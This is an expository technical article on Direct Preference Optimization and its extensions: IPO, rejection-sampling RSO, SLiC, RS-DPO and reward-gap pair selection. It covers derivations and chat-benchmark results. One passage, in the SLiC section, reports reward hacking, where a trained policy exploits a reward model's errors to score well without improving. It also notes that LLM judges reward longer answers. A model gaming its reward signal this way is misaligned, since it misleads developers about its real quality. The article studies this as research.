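# Extensions of Direct Preference Optimization: rejection sampling, self-play, DPO-Positive and length control

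## How Direct Preference Optimization works and where it fails

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, after the initial training, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then have the language model generate answers and adjust it so that its answers score higher. DPO replaces both stages with one loss function and a fixed set of pairs, so it needs no separate reward model and the language model doesn't generate answers during training.

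Researchers have modified DPO in two main ways. Some methods change where the preference pairs come from, using rejection sampling, self-play against earlier versions of the model, or repeated rounds of generating and judging answers. Others, such as DPO-Positive, length penalties and SimPO, change the loss function. Most of these methods target a fault that is visible in DPO's original equations.

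### Preference pairs, rewards and the KL penalty

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce good example answers. The resulting model is a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$, a probability distribution over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. DPO keeps one frozen copy of this model as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and trains another copy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ are the adjustable weights.

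A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "winner" and "loser"). Such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers. To turn them into something a model can optimise, both RLHF and DPO use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden numerical reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their rewards:

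$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward gap of 0 gives each answer an even chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and we will use this fact to derive DPO.

RLHF fits a reward model to the comparisons and then looks for the policy that solves

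$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over answers drawn from the policy. The divergence is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy moves towards answers that the reference model rarely produces. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The objective includes this penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those in its training data, and because the policy could otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

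### Deriving the loss

The objective above has an exact solution, and DPO comes from reading that solution backwards. Take a single prompt and divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right] = \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right].$$

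The denominator on the right looks almost like a probability distribution, except that its values need not sum to one. Dividing it by its own sum over all answers, the partition function $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs that. If $\pi^*$ denotes the repaired distribution, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $Z(x)$, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the best policy is

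$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The formula multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A small $\beta$ makes the reweighting severe.

The formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues instead took logarithms and solved for the reward:

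$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair. The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in that difference the term cancels. What remains is a formula for the preference probability that contains nothing except the probabilities of two language models. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and choosing its weights to make the recorded preferences as likely as possible, gives the DPO loss:

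$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big),$$

with the average running over all pairs in the dataset. The quantity $\hat r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. It equals $\beta$ times the answer's log-ratio, meaning the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. It is positive for answers that have become more probable since training began and negative for those that have become less so. Dropping $Z(x)$ costs no generality. Any reward function can be shifted, prompt by prompt, until $Z(x)$ equals one, and the shift alters neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

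### What a training step does

The gradient of the loss, which determines how each training step changes the weights, is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The terms in the right-hand bracket raise the preferred answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's with equal weight. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ in front weights each pair by the probability, under the current implicit reward, that the rejected answer would win. Pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly therefore get a weight above one half, and pairs that it ranks correctly by a wide margin get a weight near zero. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this factor, the model could degenerate.

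At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a weight of exactly 0.5. With the paper's default of $\beta = 0.1$, the weight falls to about 0.05 once the difference between the two log-ratios reaches 30, which means the odds between the two answers have shifted by a factor of about $10^{13}$. Small changes per token can add up to a shift this large, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens (the words and word pieces that the model emits one at a time). Spread over 300 tokens, a shift of 30 makes each token about 10% more likely.

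In the original experiments, DPO's summaries of forum posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge, compared with 57% for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. Human raters who compared the two methods directly preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters and hardly any tuning of $\beta$.

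### Four weaknesses

In principle, DPO begins by sampling two answers from the reference model and having people compare them. In practice, developers reuse public datasets of answers written by other models, as the original experiments did. The summarisation preferences compared outputs from a different, though similarly trained, SFT model. The dialogue data, Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless set of 170,000 conversations, contained answers from a large model that Rafailov and colleagues could not identify, so they built a reference model by fine-tuning another model on the preferred answers. DPO trains only on the pairs in its dataset, so the loss contains no information about answers unlike any in the data, even if the model produces them often. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) calls this problem distribution shift and says performance can suffer significantly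 where the dataset covers the possible answers poorly or differs from what the model itself would write.

Even pairs that fit the model well at the start become outdated as it trains, because the dataset is static. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) points out that, for the same reason, DPO and its usual variants never use the reference model's own answer to the prompt. Suppose a rejected answer rambles. After some training, the model may have stopped rambling and started making a subtler mistake, such as inventing a source. The dataset still has only the rambling answer as an example to avoid, and the pair's weight in the gradient has shrunk because the model already ranks it correctly. The dataset lacks the comparison that would help most at this stage, between a good answer and one with the new mistake.

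The loss also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. It falls by the same amount whether the preferred answer's log-probability rises by 30 and the rejected answer's stays the same, or the preferred answer's falls by 10 and the rejected answer's falls by 40. In the second case, both answers are less probable than before training. Because probabilities must sum to one, the probability they lost has gone to other answers, which nobody has judged. *Suan* (2026) traces the problem to the gradient, in which only the difference between the pushes on the two answers matters. A fall in the preferred answer's probability is called likelihood displacement, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a common and concerning form of over-optimisation.

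Finally, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that both RLHF and DPO systematically lengthen a model's answers, and attributes this to training data in which human annotators and reward models favour longer answers even at equal quality. The DPO loss does not distinguish longer answers that are better from those that are only longer, so if the preferred answer is usually the longer one, each step pushes the probability of longer answers up and that of shorter ones down. The implicit reward may add to the effect because it sums over tokens. Raising the log-probability of each token by 0.1 raises the total by 40 for a 400-token answer but by only 10 for a 100-token answer, so a long preferred answer gives the policy more room to widen the reward gap over the rejected one.

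### Overfitting when one answer always wins

A more theoretical objection concerns the KL penalty, which DPO inherits from RLHF and appears to preserve in its derivation. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that the penalty can become completely ineffective.

Take two answers, one of which always beats the other in the data. The Bradley-Terry model must then assign a probability of 1 to the winner. But $\sigma(z)$ only approaches 1 as $z$ goes to infinity, so the best-fitting reward gap is infinite. Putting that gap into the formula for the optimal policy gives

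$$\frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}\, e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))/\beta} \;\longrightarrow\; 0,$$

and this holds for every value of $\beta$. A developer can set the penalty as high as they like and the optimal policy still gives the losing answer a probability of zero.

A finite dataset can easily show unanimous preferences even though people are rarely unanimous. If people prefer one answer 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favor it in about half of cases ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$). Preference datasets for language models often hold a single judgement per pair, so every observed win rate is 0 or 1. There are also so many possible answers that most appear once or never, and DPO's optimum would give zero probability to an answer that appears once and loses.

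RLHF starts from the same Bradley-Terry assumption but suffers less from this problem, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute to its reward model. Developers regularise the reward model during training, so it never reaches the infinite rewards that would best fit the data, and this underfitting keeps the final policy near the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. The claim that DPO and RLHF lead to the same policy also needs qualifying, because the general proof assumes that some finite set of rewards fits the data best, and one-sided preferences violate that assumption.

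Their remedy, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), changes what the policy maximises. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds of winning, which have no upper limit. Raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.4. IPO instead maximises the win probability itself, minus the same KL penalty. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the gain weighed against the penalty is always finite.

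The resulting loss is again simple to compute. Write $h_\theta$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, the same quantity that DPO multiplies by $\beta$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h_\theta - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right], \qquad h_\theta = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

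(The original paper writes $\tau$ for $\beta$.) The target comes from counting each comparison twice, once as a win with a desired difference of $1/\beta$ and once as a loss with a desired difference of 0. The squared error is smallest halfway between the two, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. The penalty grows the further a policy overshoots this target, whereas DPO at the same point still gives the pair a weight of 0.38, about three quarters of its initial weight, and continues to increase the difference.

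In the two-answer case, if the reference model gives both answers equal probability, IPO's optimal policy chooses the winner with probability $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. This is 62% at $\beta = 1$ and 51% at $\beta = 10$, compared with 100% for DPO at both values. At $\beta = 0.1$, IPO's probability rises to 99.3%, so the benefit depends on a strong enough penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies over three answers, using data that compared each pair once and ranked the answers consistently. DPO converged on the top answer at every penalty strength they tried, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model as the penalty grew.

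Those were toy problems with three or four possible answers, and the paper left language models to future work. IPO has done less well on language models. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with both losses and compared them on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. When training started from their own SFT model, IPO won 11.8% of comparisons after an adjustment for answer length, and DPO won 15.1%. When it started from Mistral's instruction-tuned release, IPO won 20.3% and DPO 26.8%. A likely reason is that the argument concerns the exact minimum of the loss, and practical runs stop well before they reach it. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial safeguard. The infinite gap is a real property of the DPO loss, but it may not be what limits DPO in ordinary use.

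IPO also does not fix the third weakness above. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) argues that IPO controls the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, but not how far either probability is from the reference model's. An appendix by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives an example with three possible answers, where the data compare only the first two. If the loss requires a ratio of 3 to 1 between those two, probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20% satisfy it, but so do 6%, 2% and 92%.

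### How the chat benchmarks score a model

Most of the evidence for DPO's extensions comes from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, which all use a strong language model as the judge instead of human raters. Researchers usually check these benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, a public website where users ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer.

In AlpacaEval 2, the model under test and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, each answer 805 instructions. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads both answers to each instruction and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage, so the baseline scores 50% against itself. This raw win rate is very sensitive to answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised a GPT-4 model's win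 rate from 22.9% to 64.3% just by telling it to be detailed instead of concise.

Their correction, the length-controlled win rate, estimates what the score would have been had both models written answers of equal length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(\text{win on instruction } x) = \sigma\Big(a + b \tanh\big(\Delta/s\big) + c\, d_x\Big).$$

Here $a$ is the tested model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The difficulty of the instruction is $d_x$, and $c$ measures how strongly it affects the tested model. The $\tanh$ function flattens out, so very large differences in length count for little more than large ones. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over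 all instructions. With this correction, the same change of prompt moved the GPT-4 model's win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%, and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The corrected win rate is still somewhat sensitive to length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that length instructions alone shifted one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

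Arena-Hard is meant to be more difficult. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, grouped 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena by topic and had GPT-4 Turbo grade them on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. They drew 500 prompts, mostly well-defined technical problems, from the higher-scoring topics. The baseline is an older model, GPT-4-0314. The judge, usually GPT-4 Turbo, writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's on a five-point scale, from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. It rates each pair in both orders because such judges tend to favour the first answer. A Bradley-Terry model, the same one that underlies DPO, converts the resulting 1,000 judgements into a win rate against the baseline. A version with "style control" adds length and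 formatting to that model as variables, but Meng and colleagues, for example, report the plain win rate, which doesn't correct for length.

MT-Bench is the oldest and smallest of the three. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions by hand, each with a follow-up question. There are ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. DPO studies use a version with no baseline, in which GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo grades each answer by itself from 1 to 10 and the grades are averaged. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However, the average score separates models poorly. Among 20 well-known models, Li and colleagues could confidently distinguish only 22.6% of pairs on MT-Bench, compared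 with 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% on Arena-Hard. Two versions of the same model trained with slightly different losses often score within 0.1 or 0.2 points of each other on MT-Bench.

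## Choosing training pairs by rejection sampling

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced Statistical Rejection Sampling Optimization (RSO). RSO replaces DPO's existing pairs with a new dataset built from the model's own answers, favouring those with high rewards. It uses a separate reward model, which DPO had removed, but still avoids reinforcement learning, and it generates all its answers before training starts.

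### How RSO builds its dataset

RSO first trains a reward model on existing human preferences. The model takes a prompt and two answers and outputs "A" or "B". Its probability of outputting "A" estimates how likely people are to prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues used the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL, which matched held-out human preferences 73% of the time on summaries and 70% of the time on dialogue.

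The sampling step needs one score per answer, so RSO compares every candidate with the same baseline answer $y_b$, a random sample from the SFT model, and sets the baseline's reward to zero. If $\rho$ is the estimated probability that an answer $y$ beats the baseline, the Bradley-Terry model gives

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

An answer that beats the baseline 88% of the time has a reward of about 2.

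For each prompt, RSO generates 64 candidates from the SFT model and keeps eight by rejection sampling. It groups the eight into four pairs, the reward model labels the better answer in each, and the policy trains on the labeled pairs with DPO's loss. This takes 67 reward-model comparisons per prompt, 63 to score the candidates and four to label the pairs. Liu and colleagues put the overhead at under 10% of total training time, because sampling happens only once per prompt and can run in parallel.

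### The acceptance rule

RSO is designed to draw answers from $\pi_r$, the optimal policy for the learned reward. Sampling from $\pi_r$ directly would require computing the intractable sum $Z(x)$. Rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, avoids this by drawing answers from the SFT model and discarding some of them so that the rest follow $\pi_r$.

The probability of keeping an answer must be proportional to the ratio between the two distributions, $\pi_r / \pi_{\text{ref}} = e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$. This ratio can exceed 1, so we divide it by its largest value, $M = e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/Z(x)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward of any answer:

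$$\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right).$$

The $Z(x)$ term cancels. For each candidate, RSO draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and accepts the candidate if $u$ is below the acceptance probability. The true $r_{\max}$ is unknown, so RSO uses the highest reward among the candidates it has not yet accepted. After each pass through the list, it removes the accepted candidates and recalculates the maximum, which guarantees at least one acceptance per pass.

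Suppose three candidates have rewards of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.5. With $\beta = 0.5$, their acceptance probabilities in the first pass are 1, 0.37 and 0.05. With $\beta = 5$, they are 1, 0.90 and 0.74, so the filter only slightly favors higher rewards. If the first pass at $\beta = 0.5$ accepts only the top candidate, the maximum remaining reward falls to 1.5, and the other two candidates have acceptance probabilities of 1 and 0.14 in the next pass.

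As $\beta$ goes to infinity, the algorithm accepts every answer, so RSO reduces to ordinary sampling from the SFT model. As $\beta$ goes to zero, each pass accepts only the highest-scoring answer left, so eight passes select the top eight of the 64. Keeping just one answer in this limit gives best-of-N, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. RLHF papers often call best-of-N "rejection sampling", even though it involves no random acceptance.

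Liu and colleagues interpret $\beta$ as a measure of distrust in the reward model. They tried values of 0, 0.05, 0.5 and 5 on summaries, and 0.5 gave the highest win rate. However, the judge was the same reward model that had selected the answers, so relying on it too much should not have lowered the win rate. Setting $\beta = 0$ may instead have done worse because the top eight of 64 answers have similar rewards, which makes the labels on their pairs unreliable.

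The method also can't find good answers that the SFT model rarely writes. If the model produces an excellent answer once in 1,000 attempts, 94% of batches of 64 candidates will not contain it. In theory, accepted answers are guaranteed to follow the optimal policy only if the number of candidates is unlimited.

### Whether pairs must come from the optimal policy

Liu and colleagues justify RSO on statistical grounds. They describe DPO as estimating the density of the optimal policy, and they say that the maximum-likelihood estimate requires labelled pairs sampled from that policy. This does not follow, because DPO learns from which answer in a pair wins, not from which answers appear in the data. The Bradley-Terry equation gives the probability of a win for any two answers, regardless of who wrote them. They also note that the equation does not depend on how the pairs are distributed.

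In logistic regression, a researcher studying how a drug's dose affects recovery can choose the doses freely and still estimate the correct curve, as long as the model has the right form and the doses cover the relevant range. Likewise, with unlimited data covering every answer and a policy flexible enough to express the true reward, DPO would reach the same optimum from old pairs as from RSO's.

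The argument requires pairs from the policy that DPO is estimating, but RSO's settings would not provide them even with a perfect reward model. Standard DPO uses the same $\beta$ to define the optimal policy and in the loss, whereas RSO uses $\beta = 0.5$ for sampling and $\beta_{\text{loss}} = 0.05$ in the loss. A reward advantage of 1 therefore multiplies an answer's relative probability by $e^2 \approx 7$ in the distribution that RSO samples from, but by $e^{20} \approx 5 \times 10^8$ in the policy that minimises the loss.

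The source of the pairs matters when data are limited, because comparisons between answers that the final policy would never write take up space in the dataset without improving the estimates for answers it would write. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that a DPO step leaves an answer's probability unchanged if the answer lies outside the data's range. This can't be exactly true of a neural network, because all answers share the same weights, but the data still give no direct signal to favour a good answer that is missing from them.

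The choice of training pairs also matters when the policy cannot express the true reward, which statisticians call misspecification. This is the normal case, because a language model has far fewer weights than there are possible answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the closest reward function that the policy can express, and that the number of comparisons for each pair determines which function is closest. If the policy can express the true reward, these numbers don't affect the optimum.

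Their example has three answers with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable weight $\theta$ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, so making the first answer more likely makes the second less likely. Training starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three are equally likely. If nearly all the data compare the first answer with the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit those comparisons and makes the second answer, which is the best, less likely, even with unlimited, noise-free data. At $\beta = 10$, $\theta$ reaches about 0.1 and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.97. If the data instead contain equal numbers of all three comparisons, $\theta$ falls and the best answer becomes more likely.

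Both problems are reasons to sample near the answers that the trained model will write, but also to include enough bad answers to show what it should avoid. Neither makes the optimal policy the only correct source. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the starting model writes only two of three possible answers, so its samples never include the third, which is much worse. A policy can then reduce the DPO loss by ranking the first two correctly while giving most of its probability to the third.

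### What sampling and rejection each contribute

Liu and colleagues tested RSO on summaries of Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and on the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dialogue data (AnthropicHH). They trained policies with DPO's loss on three kinds of pairs: the existing human-labelled pairs, unfiltered samples from the SFT model, and RSO's filtered samples. The reward model labelled both kinds of samples. In their main automatic measure, AutoSxS, a larger model (PaLM 2-L) compares each output with the reference answer in the SFT data. Human raters also saw one output from each of the three policies and chose the best.

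| Task and measure | Existing pairs | SFT samples | RSO samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR, AutoSxS win rate, 770M policy | 67.7% | 69.0% | 71.9% |
| Reddit TL;DR, AutoSxS win rate, 11B policy | 85.0% | 85.7% | 86.0% |
| Reddit TL;DR, human raters' first choice | 21% | 10% | 48% |
| AnthropicHH, AutoSxS win rate, 770M policy | 24.0% | 39.6% | 41.0% |
| AnthropicHH, AutoSxS win rate, 11B policy | 52.8% | 66.8% | 70.3% |
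| AnthropicHH, human raters' first choice | 15% | 22% | 31% |

On dialogue, most of the improvement comes from replacing the existing pairs with the model's own samples. For the 770-million-parameter policy, this step adds 15.6 points and rejection sampling adds 1.4. For the 11-billion-parameter policy, a T5-XXL model like the reward model, the gains are 14.0 and 3.5 points. On Reddit summaries, rejection sampling adds more than replacing the pairs for the smaller policy (2.8 points against 1.3), but the two steps together add only one point for the larger policy. Liu and colleagues report the larger policy's gains over DPO as relative increases of 1.1% on summaries and 33.1% on dialogue, which correspond to 1.0 and 17.5 percentage points.

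The second column differs from the first in three ways: the answers are sampled from the model, the reward model replaces human annotators, and the prompts come from the SFT dataset instead of the preference dataset. The reward model is also 14 times the size of the smaller policy, so that policy may be learning from a more capable model's judgements. This can't explain the dialogue gain for the 11-billion-parameter policy, whose reward model is no larger than the policy itself.

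Human raters agreed that RSO was best on both tasks, but on Reddit they ranked the other two policies in the opposite order from AutoSxS. They chose the policy trained on unfiltered SFT samples 10% of the time and the one trained on existing pairs 21% of the time. First-choice votes can exaggerate the gap, because a policy that resembles the winner but is slightly worse will rarely come first. However, the raters also gave the unfiltered-sample policy a lower average quality score, 3.74 out of 5 against 3.84. On summaries, the human study is therefore better evidence for rejection sampling than AutoSxS is, and it casts doubt on the benefit of unfiltered samples. The study was modest, with 47 raters who completed a median of 16 tasks.

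A further experiment on Reddit compared RSO with a knockout tournament that uses all 64 candidates. The reward model compares the answers in pairs, the winners are paired again in the next round, and every comparison becomes a training pair. Later rounds contain only answers that have already won, so a tournament, like rejection sampling, shifts the data towards high rewards. With all 64 SFT samples, the tournament achieved an AutoSxS win rate of 71.1%, compared with 68.8% when the same samples were paired only once and 71.9% for RSO.

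The 0.8-point difference between RSO and the full tournament is too small to establish that rejection sampling is better. The paper reports 69.0% in one comparison and 68.5% in another for what looks like the same run on SFT samples, so even half a point may be noise. RSO has a practical advantage, because it trains on four pairs per prompt instead of 63. Adding a tournament to RSO's eight answers didn't improve its AutoSxS score. The quality of the answers in the pairs explains these results more easily than a need to sample from the optimal policy does.

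Training on pairs also worked better than fine-tuning on only the best candidate for each prompt, as an earlier method called RAFT does. That approach achieved 53.8% on Reddit and 25.0% on dialogue. It uses the reward model's top choice but discards the information about which answers were worse.

### SLiC's hinge loss

Liu and colleagues also compared DPO's loss with that of Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), an earlier method for training on preference pairs. In their version, SLiC minimises a hinge loss:

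$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \beta_{\text{loss}}\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big)\Big].$$

With SLiC's loss and $\beta_{\text{loss}} = 0.05$, a pair stops affecting the weights once the preferred answer's log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by 20. DPO's loss has no such cutoff. DPO resembles logistic regression, while SLiC resembles a support vector machine, which ignores examples it already classifies correctly by a sufficient margin.

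SLiC's loss contains no reference model. The original method instead includes a term that keeps the probability of a reference answer high, but Liu and colleagues dropped it because varying its weight changed the AutoSxS score by no more than half a point. They also tested a hinge loss that replaces SLiC's log-probabilities with DPO's log-ratios.

On Reddit with RSO's pairs, the original hinge loss scored 69.3% on AutoSxS, the hinge loss with log-ratios scored 70.8%, and DPO's loss scored 71.9%. But the reward model that had labelled the data ranked the original hinge loss highest, as did a second reward model trained on the same preferences. Liu and colleagues call this reward hacking, where a policy exploits a reward model's errors instead of improving. Human raters found no clear difference between DPO's loss and the hinge loss with log-ratios. Including the reference model thus seems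 to matter more than the choice between a logistic and a hinge loss.

### Selecting pairs by reward gap

RSO selects individual answers and then pairs them, but later methods often select whole pairs, usually by the difference between the two answers' rewards. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) sampled 16 answers per prompt, giving 120 possible pairs, and kept every pair whose reward gap exceeded a threshold. Their middle setting required a gap of 1.73, equivalent to the reward model giving the better answer at least an 85% chance of winning. Although the method is named after rejection sampling, it uses a fixed cutoff with no random acceptance.

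Khaki and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data and measured its win rate on 300 questions from the original AlpacaEval. Training on the existing annotated pairs gave 65.3%. Pairing the model's highest-scoring sample with its lowest gave 72.5% with the same number of pairs, and RS-DPO gave 74.2% with three times as many. The standard errors are about 2.5 points, so the model's own samples fairly clearly beat the existing pairs, but it is unclear whether using a threshold beats pairing best with worst. When they cut RS-DPO's dataset to the same size as the other two, it still scored higher on MT-Bench. The threshold needs tuning. On a different set of prompts, lowering it from 85% to 80% doubled the number of pairs but reduced the win rate from 74.9% to 67.6%.

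*Ada-RS* (2026) applies a similar filter to models that can answer with or without a separate thinking stage. It samples equal numbers of each kind of answer, accepts or rejects pairs based on their rewards, and adds a term to the DPO loss that directly raises the preferred answer's probability.

Best-versus-worst selection becomes less useful as the number of samples grows. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) increased the number of samples per prompt from 5 to 200 and found that performance fluctuated or fell. They then trained 84 models on pairs drawn from seven points in each prompt's reward distribution, which has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Models usually performed best when the rejected answer had a reward near $\mu - 2\sigma$ rather than the lowest reward. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, pairing answers near $\mu + 2\sigma$ and $\mu - 2\sigma$ gave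 a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2, about three percentage points above best-versus-worst pairs. Pairing $\mu + 2\sigma$ with $\mu + \sigma$ gave only 34.6%.

Best-versus-worst pairs also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. A terrible answer is easy to recognise, so the model can reduce its loss without learning much about its ordinary mistakes. In practice, Xiao and colleagues choose the preferred answer from all the samples but the rejected answer from only five. They use the lowest-reward answer of the five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, although for normally distributed rewards it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The rejected answer's exact position in the reward distribution may therefore matter less than avoiding both extremes.

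*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from theory. It assumes that the preferred answers come from the reference model and asks which distribution of rejected answers would lead DPO to the optimal policy. Combining its result with the formula for that policy gives

$$\pi_l(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)}.$$

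The ideal rejected answers are therefore ones the reference model would generate, with low-reward answers appearing more often. Very bad answers that the model seldom generates remain rare.

A wide gap between preferred and rejected answers may help mainly because it tends to come with better preferred answers. Pan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs in which they varied either the gap or the quality of the preferred answers and held the other roughly fixed. Better preferred answers raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with identical preferred answers raised it by only 0.8 to 1.4 points. Further supervised fine-tuning on the best answers in one dataset gave a win rate of 35.8%, close to the 37.6% from DPO when it used those same answers as preferred and the model's own answers as rejected.

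This seems to conflict with RSO's results, where imitation did much worse than training on pairs. The difference is probably due to where the good answers came from. Pan and colleagues took theirs from existing datasets and other models, so the policy could learn new things by imitating them. RSO's candidates all come from the SFT model, which can already generate them, so the policy learns more from the comparison between good and bad candidates.

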